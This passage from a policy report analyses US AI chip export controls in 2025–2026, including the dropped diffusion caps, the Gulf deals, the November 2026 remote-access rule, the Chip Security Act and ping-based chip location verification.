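The Trump administration also objected to the rule, saying it would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with other countries, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security promised a formal repeal and a replacement but gave no date or content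 for the new rule.

### Who had to bargain afterwards

Most capped countries did not have to negotiate for chips. The October 2023 controls remained, but they required licences for only a few dozen countries. Poland, Portugal and Kenya were not among them, so their companies could again buy chips without a licence or quota. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* concluded that the change opened up collaboration with countries the rule would have limited, although the US issued new guidance for exporters to check their customers more carefully.

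The Gulf states were in a different position because the 2023 controls did cover them. During Donald Trump's visit in May 2025, the United Arab Emirates agreed with the United States to build a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi. It promised to tighten its protections against chip diversion and to fund data centres in the United States at least as large as those it built at home. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 of the Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. Each company's allowance equals more than 80,000 H100-equivalents, which is well above the old national cap, but the abandoned rule would have allowed an approved national operator 100,000 H100s by the same date. It was therefore not clear at that stage that bargaining had won either company more chips than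 the rule would have allowed.

The Emirates got much better terms in July 2026. Freifeld (2026) reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the Emirati government and approved companies no longer needed licences for AI chips. The approved companies included G42, its affiliate Core42, and the local operations of Amazon, Apple and xAI. As reasons for the change, the Commerce Department cited the country's help against Iran, including during the American and Israeli strikes that began in February, and its investments in the United States, which the department valued at over $1 trillion. According to Ata's *Major US boost for UAE*, no other Arab country had received this export status, so Saudi Arabia still lacked it.

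These reasons have little to do with whether chips in Abu Dhabi are safe from theft. The same rule also provided for favourable review of applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reported that MGX had made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency issued by a company linked to the Trump family. Senator Elizabeth Warren criticised the decision and called for the commerce secretary to testify. The report does not show that the investment influenced the rule, but a published formula with stated security tests would have made it easier to check whether it did.

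US rules for China also changed in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) began to consider some chip sales there case by case. The new threshold, a score of 21,000, used the same unit as the abandoned caps but applied to each chip rather than to the country's total.

### The American AI exports programme

The US government also began to promote AI exports. In July 2025 the White House issued an executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), which declared that American AI technologies, standards and governance models should be adopted worldwide. The order directed the Commerce Department to set up a programme in which groups of companies propose complete export packages, from chips and data centres to models and applications. The government can support the packages it selects with loans and other financing. The Commerce Department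 opened the programme in October 2025 by asking industry how it should work.

The order set no quota and guaranteed no country any chips, and exporters still had to obey export controls. A package could help a country that has customers for AI but can't finance a data centre. It would also tie that country to American suppliers at every layer, making any one of them harder to replace later. This dependence would result from buying the package, whereas the old rule required governments to accept American supervision if they wanted more chips.

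### Whether bargaining gave states more autonomy

Poland and Portugal clearly gained from the end of the formula. No foreign agency now capped their chip purchases, and they had given up nothing in return. The gain lasts only as long as the United States imposes no new limits on them, and when the bureau dropped the rule, it said it intended to write another.

The Emirates gained computing power, but it is less clear that they gained autonomy. Their companies can buy more chips with less paperwork. The terms included investment abroad and, judging by the Commerce Department's reasons, military cooperation. A government that earned its chips through its conduct in one war may have to consider its chip supply before it stays out of the next. The old rule imposed intrusive conditions on data centres but did not require the host country to help against Iran.

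Bargaining also favours countries with something to offer. Kenya does not have a trillion dollars invested in the United States, and would be in a poor position if it ever needed an exemption. A formula protects such a country better in principle, because the country can see what it is entitled to and what it must do to get more. This formula offered little protection in practice, because the US government wrote it alone and dropped it after four months, before anyone had received a chip under its terms.

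## The US rule of November 2026 on chips and remote access abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the national caps in May 2025 and promised a replacement. The bureau's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), came into force on 19 November 2026. It requires an American licence for chips that will give Chinese companies a lot of computing power in a data centre abroad, and for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. It sets no quotas, and it formally repeals the caps and most of the accompanying rules, including the controls on model weights.

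The rule covers any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Calling these companies "Chinese" is a simplification, since more than twenty countries are under such an embargo, but China is the one with a large AI industry.

The rule uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, where other documents use "AI". A footnote attributes this to Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, which replaces the old term with the new one. An "SI semiconductor" is therefore an AI chip, and the rule is not specifically about machines more intelligent than people.

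### Why renting escaped the old controls

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips could rent time on them in another country. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an analysis by a Washington law firm, traces this gap to January 2009, when the Bureau of Industry and Security issued an opinion that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export. The bureau confirmed that view in 2014. A cloud customer sends data in and gets results back, and no chip crosses a border. The gap matters much more when those results are the weights of a trained model than it did when people rented servers to run websites.

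American law was much stricter about owning chips than about renting them. In May 2026 guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company, even outside China. Its January 2026 rule had kept the presumption that it would refuse such applications. A Chinese company was therefore unlikely to get permission to own chips in Malaysia, but needed no permission to rent them there.

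Renting out chips remotely is also harder to police than shipping them. Customs officers can inspect a shipment, but a rental appears as ordinary encrypted traffic between a customer's computers and a data centre. The data centre's operator knows who pays, but the payer may be a company in Singapore that resells the computing time to somebody else.

### The licence for remote access

The new rule controls remote access indirectly, by requiring a licence for the chips, although AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) describes it as treating remote access itself as an export. Anyone who exports the chips, re-exports them from a third country or transfers them within one needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre abroad that gives a Chinese company "significant" computing power, directly or through an intermediary. The rule applies to data centres "wherever located" and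 depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, although Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, described it as a limit on data centres in embargoed countries.

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The abandoned caps used the same unit. Twelve million units is equivalent to about 760 H100s, which draw just under a megawatt before cooling. A company that rented 750 H100s, just below the threshold, would need about five months at full speed to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, where the EU's extra duties begin, or ten months or more at the speeds real clusters reach. The licence therefore covers many ordinary commercial rentals as well as the clusters that could train a leading model.

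An operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting one cluster between two buildings, because the bureau adds up linked data centres that share work. A Chinese company might still rent 700 H100s from each of several unrelated operators. It would have trouble training a large model across them, but it could easily run copies of a finished one. AIAIAI.FYI reports that the chip research firm SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese developers may now train at home and run their models overseas.

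The licence requirement also applies after the chips are delivered. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later rents a large share of them to a Chinese company, its owner or operator needs a licence for the change, even if it had no part in the original purchase. American export rules often exempt foreign products that contain a small amount of American content, but Morrison Foerster warn that this exemption does not apply here, so chips built into a foreign-made server are still covered.

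The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what each user sees. A Chinese-owned shopping app can therefore keep renting chips in Singapore to suggest products. The exemption is sensible if the aim is to prevent military uses, but it is difficult to check, because the same chips could train a language model at night and nobody outside the data centre would notice.

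The bureau will judge applications case by case, which makes renting easier for a Chinese company than owning. Data centres that already had Chinese customers above the threshold must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions". Many presumably signed their contracts when the bureau's published opinions allowed them. But Morrison Foerster says the rule also contains "contestable assertions" about whether such past arrangements were legal.

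### The licence for five countries

The controls of October 2023 already required licences for a few dozen countries, and the new rule adds five. For these five, the licence requirement applies regardless of who will use the chips. It covers shipments into the country and transfers within it, and also chips made elsewhere with American technology. The stated reason is that all five present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion".

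Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent do not need this licence, but whoever exports or transfers the chips to them must report the transaction. The exemption applies only to the five-country licence, so an American company still needs permission to give Chinese customers more than the threshold.

The list can grow quickly, because the commerce secretary can add a country after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. The Commerce Department also says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion", and that they could face restrictions on their exports to the United States, new licence requirements for chips, a lower status in the American export system, and blacklisting of the companies involved. These threats are aimed at governments, which have to decide how closely to police an American rule on their own territory.

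The rule also affects chip design. Factories that make advanced chips for other companies must presume that a design is a controlled AI chip unless there is good evidence that it isn't. The rule gives designers fewer ways to overcome that presumption if they are in a country that needs a licence for AI chips, as the five now do. A Brazilian start-up could find it harder than before to have a Taiwanese factory make its processor. A country that designs its own chips to depend less on Nvidia may therefore still need US approval.

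The bureau issued the rule without prior notice or comment, so none of the five had a say beforehand. The comment period runs until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen the bureau issue a rule it had not written. A foreign government that wants the rule changed should therefore probably not start with the bureau's licensing staff.

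### A data centre in Johor

Suppose a Malaysian company builds a data centre in Johor, the state next to Singapore, and orders 5,000 H100s made in Taiwan. It hopes to rent them to a Chinese AI company, a local university and an American cloud company.

| Transaction | American licence? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The operator buys 5,000 H100s | Yes | The chips are going to a Malaysian company in Malaysia |
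| The Chinese company rents 2,000 of them | Yes | This is more than twice the threshold |
| The Chinese company rents only 500 | No further licence | This is below the threshold |
| The university rents 200 | No further licence | The customer is Malaysian and receives no chips |
| The university buys 200 second-hand and moves them to its campus | Generally yes | This is a transfer within Malaysia |
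| The American company installs its own chips in the same building | No | Its headquarters is in the United States, but the exporter must report the shipment |
| The American company rents 1,000 of its chips to a Chinese company | Yes | Its exemption does not cover remote access |

If the operator already has the Chinese contract when it orders the chips, the seller's application has to cover that use. If the contract comes later, the operator has to apply. Either way, the applicant will almost certainly have to give American officials details of a Malaysian company's customers.

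The university can rent chips without permission, but only if the US government allows the operator to have them. The American company would probably be in the same position if it rented time on the operator's chips, but unlike the university, it could bring its own chips instead.

The US government decides on every licence in the table. Malaysia's government can stop any of these transactions, for instance by refusing the data centre a power connection or by banning the Chinese contract under Malaysian law, but it can't authorise one that the US government has refused.

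American officials have no police powers in Johor, so their leverage over the operator comes from its need to buy more chips. If an operator ignored the rule, the US could bar companies from selling it more. Its existing chips would keep working, so an operator that never planned to expand might take the risk. Few are likely to, because AI chips age quickly and a data centre that can't replace them loses its customers.

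### What the five governments said

The rule followed reports about Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) summarises the allegation that Megaspeed passed more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese companies through subsidiaries in the region. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with American inspections.

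Singapore had the most to lose in reputation. Its government responded that it was a "trusted international business hub" with a strong rule of law, and that it did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to break other countries' laws. AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026) reported that Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, said Singapore and the US would stay in contact about the investigations into Megaspeed and the server maker Supermicro. She also wanted "trusted access" for legitimate businesses, according to Ng (2026), in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*. By 18 November the two countries had agreed to follow up on arrangements for such access, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026). This would be a form of assured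 access, but they had not announced any terms.

Thailand was the most accommodating. Its vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the country was "prepared" for the rule, did not want to be a place where goods pass from the United States to China, and would look more closely at data centres. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking companies how it might affect their operations and investment. Earlier in the year, Indonesian officials had raided Megaspeed's local subsidiary as part of an inquiry the FBI had requested, and found unused server racks with the GPUs missing.

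Brazil's government also began by assessing the effects, as Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026) reported. Queiroz (2026) writes in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil* that the licences could affect a supercomputer the federal government plans to buy and private data centres it is encouraging through a programme called Redata.

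Malaysia's reply is harder to interpret. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia had raised the matter with President Trump at a summit in Manila. By his account, the American condition was that chips American companies make in Malaysia could be exported only to the United States. He accepted this, saying Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its chip and electronics industries. But he would not agree to anything that stopped companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets.

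The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) presents Anwar's statement as a reply to the November rule, but that rule covers advanced chips that come into Malaysia and who uses them there. It does not require chips made in Malaysia to go to the United States. Anwar may have been describing a separate condition from trade negotiations, since he mentioned "existing agreements", or he may have confused the two. His statement is therefore weak evidence that Malaysia has accepted the licences. His refusal also doesn't directly conflict with them, because a Chinese company could build a chip factory in Malaysia without falling under the remote-access licence.

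None of these replies disputed Washington's authority over the chips. Only China threatened retaliation. It was not on the list of five, but its companies are the rule's main target. Its commerce ministry warned of countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). China could retaliate by withholding some of the refined minerals that chipmakers depend on.

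### Whether a ban on shipments needs a limit on renting

The United States has a good argument for the remote-access licence. A model trained on rented chips in Johor is just as capable as one trained on smuggled chips in Shenzhen. If the United States is right to keep advanced chips from Chinese developers, it can't consistently let them use the same chips over the internet. The bureau says it is worried about more effective weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation, and none of these depends on where the chips are. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) because it closed a gap that China had been "exploiting for years".

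The size of the gap is less clear. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) points out that the bureau gave no figure for remote use. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule came out. If most of that business was for Chinese customers, renting was a very large exception to the chip ban. But some of the delays and cancellations may be due to the new licences for the five countries, which also hold up projects with no Chinese customers.

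Unless a government rejects the premise that China should be denied these chips, it has little reason to object to the remote-access licence in particular, because the licence applies in nearly every foreign country, and to American companies abroad as well as others. One large exception is that the rule covers foreign data centres, so a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia appears to fall outside it. This exception could be defended on the ground that American authorities can watch a data centre in Virginia more closely, but it also sends customers to data centres in the United States.

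### Why these five, and why only American companies

The five-country licence needs a different justification, because the remote-access licence already covers Chinese customers in Johor. It is meant to stop chips from leaving the country where they are supposed to be. The Megaspeed allegations and the empty racks in Indonesia suggest this is a real danger in Southeast Asia, but they don't explain why Brazil is on the list. The bureau's summary gives the same short reason for all five countries, with no figures for any of them and no test a country could pass to get off the list.

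Even if the bureau has intelligence that it can't publish, it could say roughly how much of each country's supply had gone missing, or what a government would have to do to lose its high-risk status. Indonesia helped the FBI and Malaysia was checking its customs records before the rule came out, but both are on the list. Governments have less reason to cooperate if doing so doesn't affect whether they are listed.

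The exemption for American companies has a practical justification, because the United States can demand records from an American parent company, fine it and prosecute its managers, but can do little to a Malaysian company except stop selling to it. Being American does not guarantee good conduct, however. Supermicro, which features in the same investigations as Megaspeed, is American. The exemption also leaves out allies, so a Japanese or French company that builds in Johor needs the licence, though the January 2025 plan would have let companies from both countries apply to build almost anywhere.

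The exemption will favour the American companies that already dominate the market. In the five countries, they can now promise customers a delivery date, while local competitors have to wait for a licence they may not get. The host country may end up with just as many chips, but more of them will belong to companies subject to American law. For a country like Malaysia, the licence requirement may widen the sovereignty gap more than the compute divide.

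The rule is hardest to justify in the case of Brazil's supercomputer. The Brazilian government would pay for the machine and run it in Brazil under Brazilian law, but the seller would still need a US licence. As Queiroz says, a licence is not an embargo, and Washington may well approve this one. But the decision depends on American security criteria, and a new dispute between the two governments could delay it. A federal research computer is also an unlikely source of smuggled chips, since its owner has no wish to sell them and inspectors could easily count them.

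The bureau could address most of its concern about diversion by exempting any operator, whatever its nationality, that lets inspectors count its chips. The January 2025 plan offered something similar to approved operators, but with intrusive conditions. Singapore's talks on trusted access may produce such an arrangement, but it would apply only to Singapore, and Brazil would have to negotiate its own.

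## Tracking where chips are: the Chip Security Act and China's objection

An export licence determines who may receive a chip, but it doesn't show where the chip ends up. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require some way of locating advanced AI chips in every country except the United States. China has treated the idea as a threat to its security since July 2025, when its internet regulator questioned Nvidia about alleged tracking and shut-off functions in a chip for the Chinese market.

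### What the Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Act in May 2025. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in the House with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, and other members of both parties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten text on 26 March 2026, as it announced in *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). The vote was 42 to 0, according to wtfvote.us's *Chip Security Act*.

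The March text would give the commerce secretary a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that goes to a foreign country or changes hands within one. The mechanism must reliably show whether someone has diverted the chip, but it doesn't have to be in the chip itself. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as data centre inspections, company attestations, and signals that show the chip's location. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that one of these is enough and that the Commerce Department decides which.

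Attestation would be easiest for American companies. The version that Huizenga filed in June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), lets a company headquartered in the United States, or its subsidiary, periodically attest that it can account for all its chips, if it has kept continuous and secure control of them. Any other company can attest only if the commerce secretary has judged it reliable. The secretary may also set different methods for different regions and companies, so an American cloud company in Johor might sign a statement while a Malaysian company there has to admit auditors.

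The bill has become milder since 2025. The original version gave the government 180 days and required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. In Huizenga's June version, the final rule "may include" a duty to report when a check fails, and the secretary could waive the requirements if they burdened American competitiveness too much. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* estimates that the bill would cost the government only $12 million up to 2031, roughly the price of 400 H100s.

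In early December 2026, the Act was close to becoming law. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on 8 December, and AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) lists the Act as one of three chip measures in the bill. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote the same week. The negotiators were free to change the March and June wording, so the final law may divide the work between audits, attestations and signals differently.

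### How many chips smugglers move

The case for the Act depends on how many chips are smuggled, which nobody knows. American indictments and journalists' investigations have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes, which together set a minimum. In an interview, *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the trade to an iceberg. If the known schemes had moved 100,000 chips, the total would be 200,000 with half of all smuggling hidden, or a million with nine tenths hidden.

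Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Epoch AI's median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, which measures computing power rather than the number of chips, since a newer chip can be worth more than one H100. Epoch AI's range, given earlier, is also very wide.

Most smuggled chips start with a legal sale. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the usual route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia legally imports the chips, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears. A shipment may contain anywhere from a handful of chips to 10,000. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade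 data to trace other routes, including purchases by universities. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million also reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". But on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026). By 2025, American investigators had already hidden location trackers in some shipments they considered risky, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). The Act is meant to extend tracking from individual suspicious shipments to every advanced chip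 abroad, for as long as it is in use.

### How a signal can limit where a chip is

GPS is a poor way to find a chip, because satellite signals rarely get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake. The leading alternative uses the time a message takes to travel to the chip and back. It relies on "landmark" servers, which are computers at known locations that the checking party trusts. A check has four steps:

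1. The landmark server sends the chip a challenge, a random number that it has never used before, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the signed number back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against its record of that chip's identity.
4. The server converts the delay into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

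The random number stops anyone from recording a reply in advance, and the signature stops another machine from replying in the chip's place. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond and has to travel both ways, so each millisecond of delay allows for at most 100 km of distance.

Suppose the landmark server is in Singapore and the chip should be in Johor, across the strait. If a signed reply arrives after 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 200 km. A chip in Shenzhen, some 2,600 km away, would need at least about 26 milliseconds to reply, because the signal would have to travel 5,200 km through fibre. A reply in 25 milliseconds rules out Shenzhen but not all of China, since a chip in Hainan, about 2,000 km from Singapore, could reply in 20. A careful inspector would set lower limits, because radio signals travel through air about 1.5 times as fast as light travels through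 fibre, which reduces the minimum for Shenzhen to about 17 milliseconds.

A slow reply proves much less. If the Johor chip replies in 40 milliseconds, it could be up to 4,000 km away, but it could also be where it should be. Cables rarely run in a straight line, routers delay messages, and a busy chip may take a while to sign. These delays can only add time, so the inspector can repeat the test and keep the fastest result, or run the test from a landmark server closer to the chip. If the replies are still slow, the inspector has a reason to investigate but no proof of smuggling.

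A chip that doesn't reply at all is also ambiguous, because it may be in Shenzhen or just broken, switched off or waiting in a warehouse. Huizenga's June text allows for this by giving owners a reasonable time to repair a mechanism before any duty to report applies.

The secret key is the weak point, because a smuggler who copied it out of the chip could put it on an ordinary computer in Singapore, which would then send prompt replies for a chip in China. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concludes that delay-based checks are much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and suggests they could run on chips as a cheap software addition. Transformer reports that IAPS estimates the software update would cost under $1 million and the system would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each. The servers would therefore cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million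 a year worldwide, which is trivial compared with the price of the chips.

### The CSET comparison of October 2026

Feldgoise and his CSET colleagues Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared such checks with the alternatives. They looked at in-person inspections, inspections by mail or video, inventory software, and geolocation. Geolocation included GPS, delay-based pings, and estimates from the networks a chip connects to. They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

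Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The other methods fell short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability. For example, an operator could show somebody else's chips during a video inspection, or keep chips listed in the inventory months after they left.

The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. Because this result holds across so many combinations of assumptions, it probably doesn't depend on one badly chosen number. But it compares only the two methods' value for money, and it would not hold if the model left out a flaw such as a cheap way to extract the keys. The researchers didn't try to estimate how many smugglers would give up, which Feldgoise considers unknowable.

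He also says that pings have "serious limitations". One is their accuracy, which CSET puts at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Pings therefore can't reliably distinguish a data centre in Singapore from one in Johor, Malaysia, though American law may treat the two countries differently. For keeping chips out of China, this matters mainly near the Chinese border and hardly matters in Brazil. A chip that replies to a server in São Paulo within 50 milliseconds is within 5,000 km by fibre, and the nearest part of China is over 14,000 km away.

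CSET recommends inspections as a supplement, mostly to follow up on suspicious results. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, rightly points out that the Act describes the audits as "periodic", and a smuggler who knows the date can borrow enough chips to fill the racks. Unannounced inspections would make this much harder.

A host government can also stop inspections more easily than pings. Inspectors have to enter the country, so the government can refuse them visas or insist on sending its own officials along. A ping is a few bytes of internet traffic and doesn't need the government's permission. To stop pings, the government would have to know about the landmark servers and order its networks to block them.

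### China's complaint about the H20

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with American export rules for China. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips, and said American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. It offered no technical evidence that the H20 contained either technology.

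Nvidia denied that its chips had "kill switches" or backdoors and argued that both would be bad ideas. Transformer connects the Chinese complaint with the Chip Security Act, then two months old. In the same month as the complaint, a White House plan had called for the government to explore location checks on advanced chips. The regulator therefore had public evidence of what some American officials wanted, but none about the H20. It may also have had a commercial motive, since China was trying to replace Nvidia's chips with its own.

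The denial did not rule out locating chips, which is different from shutting them down, and Nvidia's chips already had much of what a location check requires. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation, told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows the processors contain the necessary key. By late November 2026, Nvidia was planning to require location verification from specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States, though it gave no start date. Its tool, Fleet Intelligence, covered 100,000 GPUs, according to Voltgrid News.

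The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, was still publicly doubtful in March 2026, when it wrote that the Act's tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in November Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America, which relays the interview, adds that the company put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account is weak evidence because he cosponsored the Act and was recalling a private conversation, but Nvidia's own tool makes it believable.

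The tool shows that Beijing was right to take the possibility of tracking seriously. It does not confirm China's complaint, because software that customers run in 2026 is not evidence that an H20 secretly reported its location in 2025. It also does not show whether tracking works against smugglers. A cloud company that wants more chips from Nvidia has good reason to keep the software running, but a shell company about to ship its chips to Shenzhen would switch it off.

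### Location, use and remote disablement

Much of the dispute comes from treating three functions as one. A chip could report where it is, it could report what it is doing and for whom, or somebody abroad could switch it off. Huizenga's June text treats them differently:

| Function | What a foreign government gains | In the June text |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting a location | Approximate knowledge of where the chip is | One of the permitted methods |
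| Reporting use | Knowledge of who uses the chip, or of what it computes | No report from the chip, but officials may demand the user's identity |
| Remote disablement | The power to stop the chip | Not required, and not prohibited |

A ping contains very little information. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that supports the Act, says the software would not reveal which models a chip trains or what data it processes. It adds that chip operators already track each GPU's temperature and power consumption, which it considers more invasive. The comparison is fair as to the amount of data, but it ignores who receives it. A Brazilian ministry may accept its own technicians monitoring a chip's temperature but still object to a foreign government knowing the chip's location.

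A ping reveals too little to catch a Chinese company that rents the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats a chip's location, its user and its use as separate things to verify. The June text partly covers the user. It would let the commerce secretary keep a record of the location and "current end-user" of each covered chip abroad, and require anyone in the supply chain to provide that information.

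The June text says that nothing in it should be read as directing the secretary to require mechanisms that hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing makes a chip stop working outside a set area.) The Act therefore does not require a kill switch, but this clause does not stop the secretary from requiring one, and the next clauses preserve the secretary's powers under other export laws. The secretary could also later require "enhanced" mechanisms, after studying ways to prevent unauthorised use of the chips. The clause would presumably apply to those too, but it still would not prohibit the secretary from requiring disablement. A foreign government that wanted firm protection would need the Act to state that the secretary may not require remote disablement.

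It would also want to check the hardware, which it can't currently do fully. A buyer can monitor a chip's network traffic and notice that it replies to pings. Proving that a chip has no hidden off switch is much harder, because the switch might do nothing until someone sent it a command. An H100 has about 80 billion transistors, and Nvidia doesn't publish the design. The chip's firmware, the built-in software that starts and manages it, must carry Nvidia's signature, so buyers can't replace it with their own. An update could also add an off switch to a chip that has none today. If Nvidia can add location checks to chips it has already sold, it can presumably add limits in the same way.

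The best protection against a remote command is to disconnect the chips from outside networks. Military and intelligence data centres often do this, but a disconnected chip can't reply to a ping. The buyer could install a gateway that lets through only the challenge and the signed reply, which are both short and have a fixed format. This would block most hidden commands, but it wouldn't prevent a shutdown that the maker had built into the chip for a certain date. Audits avoid the problem, and a host government that worries about remote disablement should probably prefer them, even though CSET found them less cost-effective.

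### Whether tracking would bring more chips to poorer countries

Supporters also say tracking would benefit buyers. Cotton's original bill says that tracking could allow more countries to receive "streamlined and larger shipments". The Center for AI Safety argues that without location checks, American officials must either restrict exports broadly or approve them and accept large-scale smuggling. With the checks, it says, officials could approve a sale to Malaysia and find out if the chips left the country.

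This is plausible for countries that need a licence because the US government fears smuggling. Brazil is the best example, since it needs American permission for advanced chips and is so far from China that even a crude ping would show the chips had not gone there. Tracking could make a licence for its government supercomputer unnecessary. Malaysia and Singapore might gain less, because the US government also worries about Chinese companies renting chips there, which a ping can't detect.

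Kenya would gain almost nothing from chip tracking, because companies there did not need a licence for Nvidia's chips after Washington dropped the national caps. The Act would instead add a requirement to their purchases. Complying might cost little, but the main obstacles for a company like Qhala are money and electricity, which a landmark server doesn't provide. Nvidia is already willing to sell to Kenyan buyers who can pay. The same is probably true of most countries in the Compute Desert, so the benefits would go mainly to middle-income and rich states that already have large data-centre projects.

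The Act does not guarantee looser export controls, even for Brazil. Under the June text, the commerce secretary would send Congress "any recommendations" for more flexible controls on chips with security mechanisms. The secretary could recommend nothing, and Congress could ignore a recommendation. Decisions so far are not encouraging. The Emirates won licence-free access in July 2026, when the Commerce Department cited military help and investment. Indonesia helped the FBI with a smuggling inquiry and was still put on the November list. Congress could write a reward for tracking into the law, for example by exempting any chip that had passed its checks for a year.

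Tracking could also reduce demand for American chips. Transformer reports the objection that governments may come to distrust hardware with surveillance features and turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. The threat is limited for now because Huawei makes fewer and worse chips than Nvidia. A small country that wants a large cluster soon has few alternatives, so it might accept tracking even if it thinks the terms are unfair.

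### Who would hold the records

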